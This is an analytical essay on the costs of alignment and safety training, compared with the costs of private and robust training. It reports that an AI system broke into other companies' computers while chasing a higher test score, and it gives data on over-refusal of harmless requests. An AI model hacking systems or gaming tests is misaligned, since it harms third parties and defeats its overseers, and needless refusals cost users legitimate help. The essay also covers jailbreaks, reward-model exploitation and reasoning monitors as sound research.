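Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take many more examples than finding one that is only accurate. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose examples form round, overlapping clouds in d dimensions. They chose the overlap so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. If an attacker can change each of an example's d numbers by up to r, a simple method reaches 99% robust accuracy with about r²√d training examples. With fewer than about r²√d / log d, no learning algorithm does meaningfully better than random guessing under attack (both figures omit constants).

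The amount of extra data needed therefore grows with the size of the input. ImageNet pictures contain about 50 times as many numbers as CIFAR-10 pictures, so for the same r the formula gives about seven times as many examples. The formula assumes the data form round clouds, which real photographs do not, so it doesn't give the number of examples they would need.

How much data robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second task, every input number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust, but rounding each number back to +1 or −1 before classification removes any small perturbation, and then one example is enough again. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed to classify them robustly.

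Under attack, their CIFAR-10 network classified almost all its training images correctly but only 47% of new ones. A shortage of training data would explain this. That explanation is consistent with the later record of 73.71%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached at a similar attack size with 500 million mostly synthetic images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in some settings.

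### Smoothing in high dimensions

Randomized smoothing has its own limit against ℓ∞ attacks because its certificates cover ℓ2 balls. To contain an ℓ∞ box of radius r in d dimensions, a ball with the same centre needs a radius of r√d, the distance to the box's corners. For an ImageNet picture and a perturbation limit of 8/255, that radius is about 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation, which would therefore have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

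Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that for noise to work for every possible classifier, its standard deviation must grow in proportion to √d at almost every pixel. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise already has the best possible dependence on d when the robustness proof uses only the winning class's share of the vote. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) derives similar limits for several kinds of noise.

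The growth with d is less harmful if the extra pixels only show the same scene at higher resolution. Doubling a picture's width and height doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the two effects cancel unless the classifier needs the fine detail that averaging removes.

These theorems also do not rule out proofs that use more information about the classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names double sampling, which also counts votes under a second kind of noise, as a possible solution, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses whether certificates can avoid the limit. The limit does not apply to interval bounds and some Lipschitz networks, because they certify the box directly.

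### The case that robustness need not reduce accuracy

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the loss of accuracy in image classification comes from current methods. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.21, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. The classes were also more than twice the attack limit apart on MNIST, a subset of ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

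If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists. It gives each image the label of the nearest class. An image changed by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so its label does not change. Tsipras and colleagues' task has no such classifier because its classes overlap.

This is only limited evidence about real images. The theorem is about all images that could occur, but Yang and colleagues measured only those in the datasets, and a larger collection might contain closer pairs. They acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs are too rare to matter on these test sets. The classifier in the proof is also defined using the full extent of every class, which a network has to learn from examples. And even if existing images are far apart, people might not give every altered image its original label, which is why Bartoldson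 and colleagues put human accuracy under attack at about 90%.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that learning from limited data is the harder part. After adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network classified 93% of training images correctly under attack but only 44% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps between training and test accuracy. In one SVHN test, it raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 94.1%. The best ordinary network scored 96.7% on clean images, so dropout recovered about half of the lost clean accuracy without new data.

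### What is left after better methods and pretraining

Pretraining on public data has reduced the measured accuracy losses more than any other change. Private training at ε = 8 lowers ImageNet accuracy by at least 54 points when the model is trained from scratch, but by only 1.8 points after pretraining on billions of other images. This is compatible with the theorems. Feldman's argument applies to labels that a model cannot predict from anything else it has seen, and pretraining makes many more labels predictable. It can't help a model predict a patient's diagnosis or a phone number that appears in one document. Part of the reduction comes from giving the pretraining data no privacy protection.

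Tighter privacy accounting, faster clipping and larger batches have removed other costs without weakening the privacy guarantee. With pretrained denoisers and classifiers, randomized smoothing also loses less accuracy on ImageNet.

Losses have been proved unavoidable only in narrower settings. A private algorithm must do worse on some convex problems, by an amount that shrinks as data grows, and with a small ε it must do worse on rare cases that the rest of the training data doesn't help predict. On some tasks, a model can't have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, and on others, robustness requires much more data. None of these theorems gives a minimum loss for a large network trained on real text or photographs.

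It is still a conjecture that robustness must reduce clean accuracy on natural images, and Yang and colleagues' measurements are evidence against it at the usual attack sizes. Making a small CIFAR-10 network certifiable lowered its clean accuracy by 10 to 20 points compared with adversarial training, and these results leave it just as uncertain whether a better certification method could avoid that loss.

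## Measured costs of alignment techniques

Most of what researchers know about alignment overhead comes from testing a model before and after alignment training. In the best-known early example, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues mixed GPT-3's original training text into the training on human feedback. This reduced the losses on every benchmark they tracked, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

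A few months earlier, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had tried a much lighter method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each request. This lowered some scores for small models, but it did not lower scores for large models and sometimes raised them.

Larger models do not always lose less performance to alignment, though. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Fine-tuning on safe sample answers lowered their scores by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points respectively, so the largest model lost the most. With direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, the loss shrank as size increased, from 6.5 points to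 2.2 and then 1.1.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, using five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They compared two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, while the examples in SafeChain contain long reasoning written by a version of DeepSeek-R1.

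They then asked 1,000 new harmful questions and counted the harmful answers. They also measured accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
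| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9 points, which left the model worse at these tests than before it was trained to reason. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so nearly all the overhead was lost performance.

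These averages are less precise than they look. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there comes from three answers, which account for almost half of its 7.1-point average loss. In 2026, another group reproduced only part of DirectRefusal's larger loss using the same model and reported training settings. The GPQA score again fell to 35.4%, but MATH500 fell to 74.4% rather than 48.8%. The two groups may have tested the model differently.

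Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Some of their own results suggest otherwise. They also applied SafeChain to a reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the same model family used to generate SafeChain's examples. It lost only one point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198, although its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on GPQA while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so a gain in safety cannot explain its loss in reasoning.

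### Cheaper recipes

The small loss for the DeepSeek model suggested that unfamiliar text might be causing the damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. They kept the original wording wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it.

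They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests, and the table shows its average afterwards.

| Safety dataset | Original wording | Model's own wording | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

Rewriting the training data recovered most of the drop in score for two of the datasets, but even the best result was nine points below the starting score. The models trained on rewritten data still gave safe responses to 96% to 98% of the prompts in three safety tests, compared with 98% to 99% for models trained on the original wording.

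In a further test, Xie and colleagues froze the model's own parameters and trained a small set of added ones on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, with a learning rate one-fifth as high. Reasoning accuracy no longer fell; it was 59.2%, slightly above the starting score, and the share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. Training on the original wording had no visible effect on safety in this setup, so that run was probably too weak to be a fair comparison. But this does not affect the result with rewritten data, which is measured against the model before safety training.

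A model may need very few examples to start refusing harmful requests. Training on only ten examples from each dataset, instead of about 1,000, still raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. Xie and colleagues infer that the model could already recognize harmful requests, and that training mainly activated this ability.

Training on ten examples made the model refuse many harmless questions. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original model answered all of them, but after the training it answered between 30% and 52%. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, raised this to 81%.

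#### Removing conflicts between updates

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats the loss as a kind of forgetting, in which an update that makes the model safer also moves its parameters in a direction that damages older abilities. The method computes a second gradient on a small set of general examples and scales it to length 1. If u is that direction and g is the safety gradient, the training step uses

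g − (g · u)u

where g · u measures how far g points along u. Subtracting this part leaves an update that, for a small enough step, does not change the loss on the general examples. The method uses one direction for helpfulness and another for truthfulness, and recalculates both every few steps because they change as the model trains.

The comparison includes two older remedies. One mixes general data into the safety training, much as Ouyang and colleagues did. The other averages the model's parameters from before and after safety training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Yong Lin et al., 2023) had found that averaging gave the best balance between alignment and retained abilities among the methods it tested. These are the results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization.

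| Training | Safety (StrongReject) | Instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training alone | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| With averaged parameters | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| With general data | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

Averaging recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points lost on IFEval, but erased 22 of the 51 points gained in safety. In this test, at least, it recovered part of the IFEval score by aligning the model less. Gradient projection kept the safety gain and almost all of the instruction-following score, but did slightly worse than safety training alone on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The small general sample may not have covered everything MMLU tests.

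Projection also lengthened fine-tuning by 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. Both methods use negligible compute compared with pretraining.

#### Reinforcement learning and false refusals

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar projection with reinforcement learning. A separate language model scores each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning considers the request's safety, whether the whole response is harmless, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful safe advice. Training also includes mathematics and coding problems, whose answers a program can check.

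After safety training, the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose by 1.5 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 points for the one with 7 billion, and rose by 0.5 points for the one with 14 billion. The MMLU score of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. By these measures, safety training reduced performance very little.

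Safety training did make the seven-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests. On harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding such prompts to the training data, with rewards for answering them, reduced the rate to 22.3%. The safety scores reported alongside the reasoning results match those of the version that refuses 47.7%, so Sun and colleagues seem to have measured the nearly unchanged reasoning scores on that version. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because few of their requests look so suspicious.

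The large losses in *Safety Tax* therefore reflect particular training recipes more than the goal of refusing harmful requests. Training on 1,000 near-identical refusals lowered the reasoning accuracy of Huang's model by 30.9 points. A year later, other recipes achieved similar refusal rates with little or no loss. Similarly, De and colleagues greatly raised the accuracy of private training under the same privacy guarantee.

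Alignment recipes are harder to compare than private training recipes, because a safety benchmark does not fix what a new recipe has to achieve the way a privacy budget does. A recipe may preserve mathematics scores but make the model refuse more harmless requests, so an estimate of the overhead has to count both lower scores and added refusals.

### Classifiers outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add classifiers that read its conversations and block harmful content. The main overhead is then inference compute, which researchers can report directly as a percentage, without converting lost accuracy into compute.

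*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system of classifiers for Anthropic's Claude models. The classifiers learn from examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway through. An early prototype was very hard to circumvent but would have refused about 44% of users' traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

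The improved version increased inference compute by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations). In automated tests, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 86% to under 5%. These figures are for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When extended to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same approach had a refusal rate of about 1.74%, so the overhead depends on how much the developer wants to block.

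#### What the 3.5% refers to

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a "relative compute overhead" of 3.5% for the next version of the classifier system. This is 3.5% of the previous system's overhead, not of the model's own compute. If the previous system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%. The compute multiplier therefore fell from about 1.24 to 1.01 within a year.

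Most of the saving comes from reusing the model's existing computations. As Claude writes, it computes internal values for every token, and a simple formula called a linear probe uses them to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations. Only the 5.5% of conversations that the probe flags go to a separate classifier. Anthropic had earlier found that a classifier built on the model's own computations could work well while adding only about one layer's worth of compute.

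Most of the reported fall in refusals must have causes other than the new design, such as different thresholds or training data. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% of real traffic that the new system flagged in a month-long trial with the earlier 0.38%, but their own comparison gives the previous generation of classifiers a refusal rate of 0.073%. Compared with that rate, the new design reduced refusals by about a third. Some of the flagged conversations may also have been harmful, in which case refusing them was not a cost.

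These classifiers have some of the lowest measured overhead of any safeguard, and they run on a commercial system rather than a small research model. But they only stop people from getting help with certain weapons, and do not align the model itself with what its users want.

### Alignment during pretraining

Developers can also start alignment before fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and gave some of them about 1% more text in which AI systems face a tempting but harmful option and choose the safe one. The models were then tested on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra text chose it 9% of the time. On separate questions that none of the extra text was written to match, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

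The difference remained after both models later went through the same fine-tuning. The rates were then 34% and 9% when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Training compute increases by about 1%, not counting the compute used to generate the text. Average performance on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the text appeared throughout training, and to 47% when it appeared only near the end. The second approach also used far less extra text, about 500 million tokens.

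Some individual scores changed more than the average. With the text included throughout training, the score on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The score for following instructions did not change. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers could not repeat runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. A gap of two to four points could partly be noise.

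### Unequal costs across languages

Private training lowers accuracy most for some groups with little data, and safety training can also affect users unequally. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies altered by an existing technique, which finds the direction in a model's internal values associated with refusing and removes it from the parameters. Both versions of each model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and a language model judged which answer was more helpful.

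Their "safety cost" is the rate at which the judge prefers the version without safety training. The table shows how much higher this rate was, on average, in the other five languages than in English.

| Model | Gap to English, in points | Gap for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Safety training clearly reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English in only two of the four models that Yoon and colleagues tested, and the gap was reversed in Qwen3. Their conclusion that users of other languages consistently lose more helpfulness is therefore too strong. They attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that has little effect outside English, so those users get more helpful answers but weaker protection.

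Refusals account for only part of the difference, so counting them would miss some of the loss. On two of the three sets of questions, the models refused at similar rates with and without safety training, but the safety-trained versions often gave less practical or less complete answers.

The measure is also relative, so two equally helpful versions would give a safety cost of about 50%, not zero. In a follow-up check on three of the models, the judge preferred the safety-trained version 68% of the time in English, 64% in Chinese, 59% in Thai and 56% in Korean. Safety training seems to have made answers better on the whole, with a smaller benefit outside English. But altering the models may have slightly damaged them, which would make safety training look better than it is.

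### Readable reasoning and delay

Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can sometimes get similar performance and more easily monitored reasoning by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model usually needs more inference compute in total, and the researchers call this extra compute the "monitorability tax".

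The compute overhead depends on which two models the developer is choosing between. For example, if a model one-fifth the size had to write eight times as many tokens, it would use 1.6 times as much compute as the larger one, an overhead of 60%.

The evidence on delay is the least systematic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI system had broken into other companies' computers while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The article does not give the length of the pause.

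Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The six-week delay is an imprecise measure of alignment overhead because some of the time is for security, the delay could grow, and smaller experiments continue in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If they are right, the length of a delay in one training run overstates how far a developer falls behind.

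A delay also improves safety only if the developer uses the time well. When Anthropic announced an earlier, temporary slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time to develop serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

### Average scores and small models

Almost all of these studies measure safety as an average over a fixed set of prompts, and the result can depend heavily on the set. One of Xie and colleagues' models, trained on R1-ACT, gave safe responses to 98.4% of prompts on average across three tests, but 40% of its answers on a fourth test, BeaverTails, were harmful. Whether the model became safe in return for its loss of reasoning accuracy depends on which tests one relies on.

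Even a perfect score on these tests would not prove that a model is aligned, because a refusal test, unlike a robustness certificate, covers only the cases someone has tried. Most of the tests also check only whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a small part of trying to do what people want. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to measuring alignment, with questions about deception and seeking power, but its models only choose between two described actions. They are not capable enough for realistic tests in which a model uses tools and works through a long task.

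The recent studies are also limited by model size. Most used open models, many of which have seven or eight billion parameters. Only one of the open models, DeepSeek-R1, has more than 72 billion, with 671 billion. Small models may exaggerate the loss. On the three reasoning tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both a seven-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal in its original wording lowered the average score by 47 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger.

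Outside researchers cannot easily fill this gap. Yoon and colleagues had to alter each model's parameters to create a version without safety training, and outsiders can do this only if the developer has published the parameters. For the most capable closed models, only the companies that built them can make the same comparison.

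## Whether the size and trend of these costs carry over to alignment

Using the costs of private and robust training to predict alignment overhead relies on an argument from analogy. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. Private and robust training impose requirements that ordinary training does not meet.
2. Their cost comes from those requirements.
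3. Alignment imposes a requirement of the same kind.
4. Its cost will therefore be of similar size and follow a similar trend.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that DensePure, then the best certified classifier on ImageNet, labelled 84% of clean images correctly in 2022, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached in 2018. The essay calls this difference a "robustness tax" and describes it as analogous to the alignment tax, but does not claim that the two are equally large.

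Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) trace the idea of alignment back to research on adversarial attacks against image classifiers in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT course. This history also gives some support for treating the requirements as related, but a shared origin is weak evidence that their costs are similar.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since ordinary training provides neither guarantee. The second and third are much less secure.

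### How much of the cost comes from the requirement

With weak privacy guarantees, most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the training method and the shortage of data rather than from the guarantee itself. De and colleagues used better methods to greatly raise private accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same guarantee, which would have been impossible if the guarantee alone determined the loss. Under Feldman's model of rare cases, a guarantee as weak as ε = 8 should force almost no loss.

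The requirement therefore makes some overhead unavoidable but doesn't determine how much, which makes the analogy less useful for predicting the size of alignment overhead. The fields do share a pattern, though, because newer safety methods for reasoning models also avoid most of the accuracy loss of the first ones.

Such progress can stall. The best accuracy for private training from scratch on ImageNet has barely risen since 2022, so a developer who has halved an overhead cannot assume that the rest can also be removed.

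### Whether alignment is the same kind of requirement

#### Every case or the average case

Differential privacy guarantees and robustness certificates must hold in every case they cover, while most alignment tests measure average behaviour over a set of prompts.

The gap between the two can be large. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000. It has a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 random prompts without a failure, but someone who tried 100,000 prompts would almost certainly find one.

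A developer who only needs good average behaviour can also leave unfixed the cases that would reduce performance most. If 1% of requests account for most of the lost performance, a model can go on handling them badly and still score 99% for safety, whereas a proof allows no such exceptions. In Melis and colleagues' tests at the larger perturbation limit, training a small CIFAR-10 network to be certifiable lowered its clean accuracy by 20 points compared with adversarial training. Using certified training to predict how much performance is lost in achieving good average behaviour would include those 20 points, even though average behaviour does not need a proof.

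#### Removing information or adding it

Private training lowers accuracy because clipping and noise remove part of what the model could learn from each example. Certified training also lowers accuracy, because it stops a network from using features that help on clean images but are easy to disturb.

Most alignment training adds information about what people want, and it may not need to add much. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ten examples were enough to make a model respond safely to most harmful requests, apparently because it could already recognise them. The side effects, such as refusals of harmless questions, came from overly crude training rather than from withholding information.

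Some safety goals do require removing a capability, such as the ability to help with chemical weapons. Young points out in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026) that advanced chemistry and the ability to reason about dangerous compounds may depend on the same knowledge. If so, a developer cannot remove one without damaging the other. Private training is a better guide to the cost of these goals, because it also prevents a model from learning things that would improve its answers.

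#### A requirement that nobody can fully state

Trying to do what people want has no definition as exact as that of a privacy budget or a certified radius. This is an obstacle for "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to prove that AI systems are safe. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, notes that the proposal adds a formal safety specification to the kind of modelling engineers already do for bridges and buildings.

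Exact definitions generally get harder to write as software gets closer to its users. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares a database to a car's engine, whose function engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, which has no formula for being good. An AI assistant is more like the seat because it talks directly to people.

Narrower safety properties may be easier to state. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote abstract from the programming languages conference PLDI, describes ways to certify that models write secure code and to certify catastrophic risks in conversations.

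The lack of a definition of alignment could make the measured overhead too low or too high. A developer who trains a model to refuse a fixed list of requests may find a small overhead, but only for a small part of alignment. Working out what to require also takes effort. In private training, this mostly means choosing ε, δ and the unit to protect.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents, found that translating ordinary language into formal rules is a bottleneck. Systems that do this usually produce valid syntax but often get the meaning wrong. None of the approaches it covers is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while also keeping the agent as useful.

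#### A property that users want

Privacy protects the people whose data trained the model, who may never use the model themselves. Certified robustness matters to users mainly if someone attacks the system. But users do notice whether a model is trying to help them. Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size, and probably would have preferred it even if the pretrained models had used much more compute for each answer, so the overhead for this part of alignment can be strongly negative.

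Other parts of alignment protect third parties against the user's wishes. Someone who wants help with a weapon gains nothing from a refusal, and mistaken refusals hurt honest users. A developer has less commercial reason to accept these drawbacks, just as it has less reason to accept lower accuracy to protect strangers' privacy.

### When alignment has to hold in every case

All of these differences matter for a chatbot that only has to behave well most of the time. But if attackers are searching for failures, or if a single failure could be catastrophic, the system has to behave well even in the worst case, which makes alignment much closer to certified robustness.

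FAR.AI's essay argues that the system a developer is trying to align may itself be the attacker. Many alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main model. In RLHF, the helper is a model that predicts how people would rank answers. If some strange answers score well without being good, training tends to find them. The essay notes that such helpers give high scores to some gibberish, so developers have to penalise the main model for moving too far from its starting point.

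It rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and for methods in which AI systems help people judge answers. The risk is lower when the main model only imitates examples, or when an assisting AI system's judgment is not part of the training signal.

Greater capability does not necessarily make a system robust. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. Their program used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of games against a version that plays better than any human. It still won 76% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions. In its 2023 essay, the group estimated a 20% probability that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would. These probabilities are one group's judgements, but the Go results are direct evidence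 that a very capable system can remain easy to exploit.

The measured costs of certification are still only a rough guide to the cost of worst-case alignment, and could be wrong in either direction. Certified accuracy counts every unproved label as a failure. FAR.AI's standard for solving robustness is much more lenient, and so should be easier to meet. It requires only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. An AI system could meet it even if an attacker could trick the system into conceding 10% more in a trade.

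But certificates cover only small changes to an input, whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything. According to the essay, no defence worked against unrestricted attacks outside toy problems, and defending against one kind of attack can weaken a system against another. It is unclear which of these effects is larger, so the number of points lost on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet does not carry over even here.

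#### Applying strict safety to a few actions

Expensive safeguards might be affordable if only a few actions need them. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of spending 100 times the usual compute on 0.1% of an AI system's actions. If all actions normally take the same compute, the multiplier is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

or an overhead of about 10%. The calculation depends on recognising the dangerous actions. If the system has to treat 1% of actions as dangerous to avoid missing any, the multiplier rises to 1.99 and the overhead to 99%. An attacker would also try to make a dangerous action look routine, so the component that selects actions for extra checks has to be robust too.

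Checking actions one by one may also fail to make the whole task safe. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that use software tools to carry out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task, a problem the survey calls the "verifier tax". An estimate that counts only blocked actions would miss the tasks the agent then fails to finish.

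### Why the trends differ

In its essay, FAR.AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and capabilities improve with scale. The gap between them widens if robustness improves more slowly and eventually closes if it improves faster. FAR.AI knew of no quantitative scaling laws for robustness in 2023, but Bartoldson and colleagues published some a year later.

Whether the gap between clean and certified accuracy grows with model size can depend on how one measures it. When Hu and colleagues made their LipNeXt network four times as wide, the gap grew from 17.6 to 21.7 percentage points, but the share of correct answers that could be certified hardly changed, from 57% to 58%.

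In private training with a fixed ε and a fixed number of people, extra compute eventually stops helping because each use of the data consumes some of the privacy budget. Alignment training has no such budget, so a developer can reuse an example as often as it helps, and does not need huge batches to average out the noise that private training adds. The scaling laws for private training are therefore no reason to expect alignment to favour small models or to stop benefiting from compute at a similar point.

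### Young's theory of alignment overhead

Young offers a theory of how alignment overhead itself should change with scale. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this d-dimensional space, v, and each capability to another, c. Both are vectors of length 1. Alignment training shifts the list of numbers by a vector δ, whose length can be at most B because training penalises large changes to the model. Then

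safety gain = v · δ

capability change = c · δ

The "tax rate", τ, measures how much of the safety direction, v, lies in the subspace spanned by the capability directions. It is the squared length of v's projection onto that subspace. With a single capability at an angle α to v, τ = cos²α.

Suppose the angle is 120°. Its cosine is −0.5, so τ is 0.25. If training shifts the representation as far as it can in the safety direction, safety improves by B and the capability falls by 0.5B. The developer can instead shift it at right angles to the capability direction. The capability then stays the same, and safety improves by

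B × √(1 − τ) = 0.87B

so avoiding any loss of capability costs 13% of the possible safety gain. The gradient projection method tested on Qwen2.5 uses the same idea, except that it projects changes to the model's parameters.

An angle of 60° also gives a τ of 0.25, but its cosine is +0.5, so a shift towards safety improves the capability. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate measures how strongly safety and a capability are linked, but not whether improving one harms or helps the other. Young says a τ of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the paper's own definitions, this is true only if the two directions are opposite, because safety and capability improve together if the directions are the same.

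#### A fixed part and a part that shrinks

Young then splits the tax rate into two parts, which in the simplest case gives, on average,

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The fixed part, τ₀, comes from capabilities that are linked to safety in the data. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for example, both require a model to work out what readers believe and anticipate their objections. If the skills are the same, making the model larger will not separate them.

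The remaining part comes from m′ capabilities unrelated to safety. They overlap with it only because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, which shrinks as the model gets wider.

With a τ₀ of 0.05 and 100 unrelated capabilities, the tax rate would be about 0.15 at a width of 1,000 and 0.06 at a width of 10,000, and it would approach 0.05 as width increased further. But if the number of unrelated capabilities also grew tenfold, the rate would stay at 0.15. Under this theory, larger models therefore have a lower tax rate only if their width grows faster than their number of unrelated capabilities.

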